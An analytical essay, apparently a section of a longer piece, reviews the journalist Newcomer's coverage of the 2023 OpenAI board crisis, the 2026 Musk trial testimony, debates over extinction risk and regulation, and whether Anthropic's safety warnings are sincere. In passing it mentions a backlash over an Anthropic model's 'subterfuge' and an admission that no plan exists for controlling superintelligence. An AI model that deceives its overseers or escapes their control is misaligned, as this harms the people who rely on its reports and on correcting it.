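Two months later, in a podcast interview, Toner gave the examples that the board had withheld in 2023. She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had also co-written a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that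 after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. Altman replied that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* found these claims mostly unconvincing. The board probably learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, but the underlying model had been available for months and OpenAI didn't expect the launch to be a big event. OpenAI said Altman had no financial interest in the fund. The evidence that he had lied to get rid of Toner was "far from decisive", and Toner was then the only named person making that accusation. The claim about safety processes could be serious, but she hadn't given any details. That claim matters most for Newcomer's argument because, if it is true, the directors couldn't judge how safe OpenAI's work was without relying on Altman,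 whom they didn't believe.

At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His document was 52 pages long, and he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Newcomer was therefore right when he guessed that weekend that the decision had been building for a long time and didn't depend on one secret.

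Sutskever's testimony carries particular weight because his stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion, gave him a reason to protect the company. But he now runs a competitor, and in 2023 he signed the letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he signed it to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Altman rejected the accusations and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

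The court never decided who was right, because the jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. There is now much more evidence that the directors sincerely distrusted Altman than there was when Newcomer wrote, but no court has found that he lied to them.

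### What happened to nonprofit control

Newcomer had wanted the board to explain how OpenAI could go on without Altman. That weekend, the directors met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, Reuters reported, though Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea. The board never presented a plan to the public.

Altman returned to OpenAI instead of starting a new company. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, at the end of 2024. So Newcomer was right to worry that a failed firing might strengthen Altman, though he expected that to happen outside OpenAI.

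OpenAI restructured in 2025. Its business is now OpenAI Group PBC (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial*, 2026), a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Goldman, the nonprofit's board no longer has sole control over the business. Newcomer based his 2023 defense of the board on that sole control, so the same argument would be weaker today.

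The trial also produced some support for his suspicion that OpenAI had used its nonprofit status as a shield. Brockman acknowledged in a November 2017 journal entry that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation within months. The judge cited the entry when she let the case go to trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The entry is a private note by one founder, written years before Altman spoke to Congress, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders knew early on that the nonprofit commitment might not last.

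David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. He also said that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more, The Mendocino Voice reported. Newcomer's case for the nonprofit rested on having directors who were free to frustrate investors, not on its wealth. A $200 billion stake gives the nonprofit a financial interest like an investor's.

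## What has Newcomer said about doomers, accelerationists and lab safety claims?

Newcomer released a podcast episode called "AI Kills Us All" a month before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. It was the second in a six-part series he made with Max Child and James Wilsterman ahead of their autumn summit. The three played out doomsday scenarios and talked about how science fiction writers had imagined AI going wrong. Newcomer then interviewed Daniel H. Wilson, a roboticist and novelist who wrote *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* and has helped the military think through dystopian technologies.

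In first-person show notes, which Winamp's *Dead Cat* reproduces, Newcomer wrote that many of the most credible people in AI saw "a real chance" of things turning out very badly. He cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. "That's comforting," Newcomer added. He noted that even by Amodei's estimate the most likely outcome was "a more boring one", in which AI doesn't destroy humanity, but wrote that "the fact that there's a chance is certainly worth considering".

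Newcomer was deferring to experts and saying that a modest chance of disaster deserves attention, which is far from being a doomer. The percentages are Amodei's, and Newcomer gave no number of his own, either then or in his June 2026 essay on Anthropic.

He opened the conversation with Wilson by telling a fable from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some sparrows decide to find an owl egg so that the owl can help build their nests and watch out for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. Their elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, which they find very difficult without an owl to practice on.

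The fable is usually read as a warning against building something before you can control it, and Newcomer evidently thought the warning was worth considering. But it also offers a decent argument for building first, because the sparrows who stay behind need an owl to study. Anthropic similarly justifies building frontier models by saying that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

### Competing visions at the 2023 summits

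Guests were already arguing about AI risk at Newcomer's first Cerebral Valley AI Summit, in March 2023. Ali Ghodsi of Databricks thought it was too late to pause AI research, according to Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit*. Ghodsi expected AI to make people 10 to 100 times more productive, including people with bad intentions, whom he wanted to counter with better AI tools.

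At the second summit that November, Newcomer interviewed the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla and billed them as offering "competing visions of our AI future", though they largely agreed about extinction risk. Khosla called existential risk "nonsensical" talk from academics with nothing better to do, but he took biological and cyber risks seriously. Newcomer (2023) told his readers in *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2* that Hoffman wasn't particularly worried either. The two investors disagreed about whether to ban TikTok, and Khosla opposed open-source AI because he thought China would benefit from it.

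The worried guests were Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Newcomer called Karnofsky the strongest voice for caution. Karnofsky wanted red lines that would force a company to stop work if its models outgrew its ability to contain them. Newcomer admired Suleyman as a thinker but teased him that his book, *The Coming Wave*, could feel like the work of someone "locked away in the pandemic" and afraid that his life's work would bring on the end times.

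Newcomer put the disagreement on stage without saying who was right, but he was more willing to point out a guest's interests. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board and had been an early funder of OpenAI, insisted that big companies weren't holding startups back. According to the show notes, he wasn't concerned about, "er, his own companies having too much power".

Naveen Rao, whose company Ghodsi had bought, made the most concrete case against worrying. He said cost alone would keep existential risk away for a long time, and that people should concentrate on disinformation and robot safety. The amount Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing power suggests that cost is a weak barrier.

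### Andreessen and the accelerationists

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist" manifesto that Fortune (2023) described as a defense of infinite growth and a "tirade against collectivism, institutions, and risk management". Newcomer asked Hoffman about it on stage the next month, and wrote disapprovingly in the show notes that the manifesto "denigrates the very idea of government oversight". Hoffman was blunter, saying it was "kind of dumb" to think a major technology couldn't have negative side effects.

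A year later, Amodei attacked another of Andreessen's arguments on the same stage, that restricting AI "means restricting math, software, and chips". According to Fortune (2024), Amodei replied that a brain is just math too, and that by this logic nobody should have been afraid of Hitler. His reply rebuts the slogan but doesn't address the more practical worry that rules on software are hard to write and easy to get wrong.

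Newcomer interviewed Amodei and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, at that summit. In *Fear-Mongering & Forecasting*, he wrote that he prepared by listening to old interviews, talking to investors and brainstorming with Claude and ChatGPT. It is unclear from the title whom, if anyone, he was accusing of fear-mongering. He added no verdict when he shared the recording in *Listen to Anthropic's Dario Amodei from Cerebral Valley*.

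In January 2025, as technology executives adjusted to Donald Trump's return to office, Newcomer and Madeline Renbarger used a podcast episode called "Grit vs Grift" to "make the case for business leaders to abide by important ethical norms". They also discussed Stargate, the data center venture from OpenAI and SoftBank. The quotation comes from the episode's description on MyPodcastData, which doesn't list the norms or connect them to AI safety. The episode is therefore evidence of little more than Newcomer's belief that business leaders have duties beyond making money.

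He revealed more of his own views in April 2026, when he interviewed Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who helps shape the character of its model Claude. Much of the conversation was about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. In the official transcript, Newcomer Pod's *Amanda Askell on AI Consciousness, Claude & Silicon Valley’s Biggest Fear* (2026), he asked about Elon Musk's "absolute like hatred" of the idea. He grouped Musk with Andreessen, who had spoken against introspection, and asked what Askell made of the "backlash to any sort of intentionality" in building models. That transcript doesn't label the speakers, but an unofficial one, *A New Kind of Entity*, attributes these questions to Newcomer.

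Newcomer's question was leading, and Askell didn't entirely go along with it. She recalled that Musk had suggested Grok, his company's model, might need a constitution. She also said some critics want AI to be more like a tool because a model with its own values may act on them in ways people don't want. This second point is the best reply to Newcomer, because someone can oppose giving Claude a conscience out of caution and may have nothing in common with Andreessen.

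Newcomer found it moving that Anthropic wants Claude to treat its values as its own, as a parent might hope a child would. But he said there was also a "very dark" version, in which one party has so much control that the other absorbs its morals. He was also skeptical when he discussed how Anthropic had started scoring models on how well they followed the constitution, which he said felt like "an impossible task to grade". Askell agreed that it was very hard. She said her team checked its automated graders against people's rankings of sample answers, which were imperfect but roughly tracked what the team cared about. Newcomer didn't press the objection, but it was a good one, because Anthropic wrote the standard, trained the model on it and graded the results.

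That spring, the journalist Kara Swisher said on the podcast that she would rather have Ted Cruz than the industry make decisions about AI, and Khosla returned to say that most people underestimate the speed of AI progress. Podfriend's episode descriptions for *Newcomer Pod* don't show whether Newcomer agreed with either of them.

### Is Anthropic sincere, or is it marketing?

In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company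 agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

In January 2026, Newcomer's colleagues Weber and Renbarger (2026) published the newsletter's first long defense of Amodei, *Anthropic’s Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost*. In the piece, which Newcomer didn't sign, they praised Amodei's 19,000-word essay on AI risk and wrote, "You don't have to be a doomer to see the logic in that."

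Newcomer did sign the next essay, *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026), published on June 12, 2026. In it, he and Dotan argued that Anthropic's message "Is Good Marketing Because It's Sincere". That week Amodei had asked for models to be regulated as seriously as cars, airplanes and drugs, and told ABC News that he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases "in a narrow way". At one point the essay switches to "my personal view" without identifying the writer. It is probably Newcomer, because the passage is about self-driving cars, which he had already used as an example of early hype in 2023.

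Newcomer and Dotan agreed with much of what the cynics say. They wrote that regulation often helps established companies, and that Facebook once asked for rules in what looked like a calculated attempt to pass its problems to legislators. They also accepted that dire warnings advertise a product, since every company wants a model powerful enough to be frightening.

Newcomer and Dotan answered by pointing to Anthropic's record. Its founders came out of effective altruism, a movement that took AI danger seriously early on, and had worried about the release of ChatGPT. Newcomer and Dotan thought the founders had perhaps been overcautious and sometimes channeled "a little too much science fiction", but were "on the level". They found it funny that this had helped Anthropic commercially. In their view, Anthropic was recruiting and keeping the best researchers by welcoming scrutiny, while a political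 fund backed by an OpenAI founder was putting off OpenAI's own staff.

The founders' record is a good reason to believe their fear is real, because they were worried before there was much money in saying so. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which the essay doesn't mention, is another. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was close to declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which would have forced military contractors to cut ties with it, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A company that only wanted favors from the government would probably have avoided that fight. Newcomer discussed the dispute on his podcast in March, but the episode's description doesn't show which side he took.

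But a company can believe its own warnings and still propose laws that suit it, so Anthropic's sincerity doesn't settle whether its rules would be good. Newcomer and Dotan's better argument is that the proposal would exempt small developers. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Sacks could still reply that a well-funded challenger would cross those thresholds just as it began to threaten Anthropic. Anthropic would face the same rules, but it would have had years to prepare for them.

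In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had repeated the capture charge on his podcast, All-In, after the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This hearsay is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, and the concern about challengers doesn't depend on it.

A harder objection comes from people who share Amodei's fears. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accused Anthropic of having watered down safety bills. It pointed out that Amodei warns about undemocratic countries with large data centers while letting those countries invest in his company. It also pointed out that he wants AI companies to be well governed while reportedly planning a stock market listing that would weaken Anthropic's governance. Amodei needn't be lying for these criticisms to hold, but they do mean that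 a long record of saying the right things isn't enough, and Newcomer and Dotan hardly look at what Anthropic has done under commercial pressure. The news summary at the top of their issue mentions a backlash over "Fable's subterfuge", a reference to Anthropic's new model, but they don't discuss it in their case for the company's honesty.

The disagreement sharpened that autumn. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk above 10% within a decade and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took this for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of the listing. Admitting to having no plan is unlikely to help sell shares, so Newcomer and Dotan's reading from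 June looks more plausible than the fear-marketing one.

It also creates a problem for them, because they treated sincerity as a point in Anthropic's favor. A company that sincerely expects such a risk and keeps building has more to explain than one that is exaggerating the risk. In late November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public".

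### What changed between 2023 and 2026

On the substance of Anthropic's position, the June essay says that "it really feels like a matter of when not if". This sounds much more alarmed than "worth considering", but the subject had also changed. In 2023 Newcomer was writing about AI that might destroy humanity, while the concerns he and Dotan listed in 2026 were cybersecurity, bioweapons, government surveillance and autonomous weapons. Someone can expect all of these serious dangers without expecting extinction.

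Newcomer uses self-driving cars to argue that AI's dangers are a matter of "when not if." He says researchers convinced themselves and everyone else that the cars would soon be everywhere, but the last details took many more years to work out before Waymo's robotaxis began to succeed. AI's dangers may likewise arrive later than Anthropic's "true-believer researchers" expect, and he thinks the worst outcome of acting now is that "we're prepared" a few years early.

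The analogy is stronger on timing than on danger, because Waymo is evidence that engineers can correctly predict what a machine will eventually do, but not that they can predict the harm it will cause. Accelerationists would add that acting early has risks, since bad rules can delay useful products and are hard to repeal. AI's dangers may also arrive sooner than the analogy suggests. By late October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was already covering fears of an AI-driven "Hackpocalypse".

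Newcomer's view of regulation changed more than his view of extinction, or at least he became more willing to state it. In 2023 he asked Hoffman and Khosla about government oversight and mostly let them answer. In 2026 he called Anthropic's plea for rules "real leadership" and warned readers against "smug hostility to regulations". He isn't known to have taken a side on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, so the June essay is the best guide to what he wants. But he and Dotan didn't say in it whether the government should be able to block a release, or whether federal law should override the state laws Sacks was complaining about.
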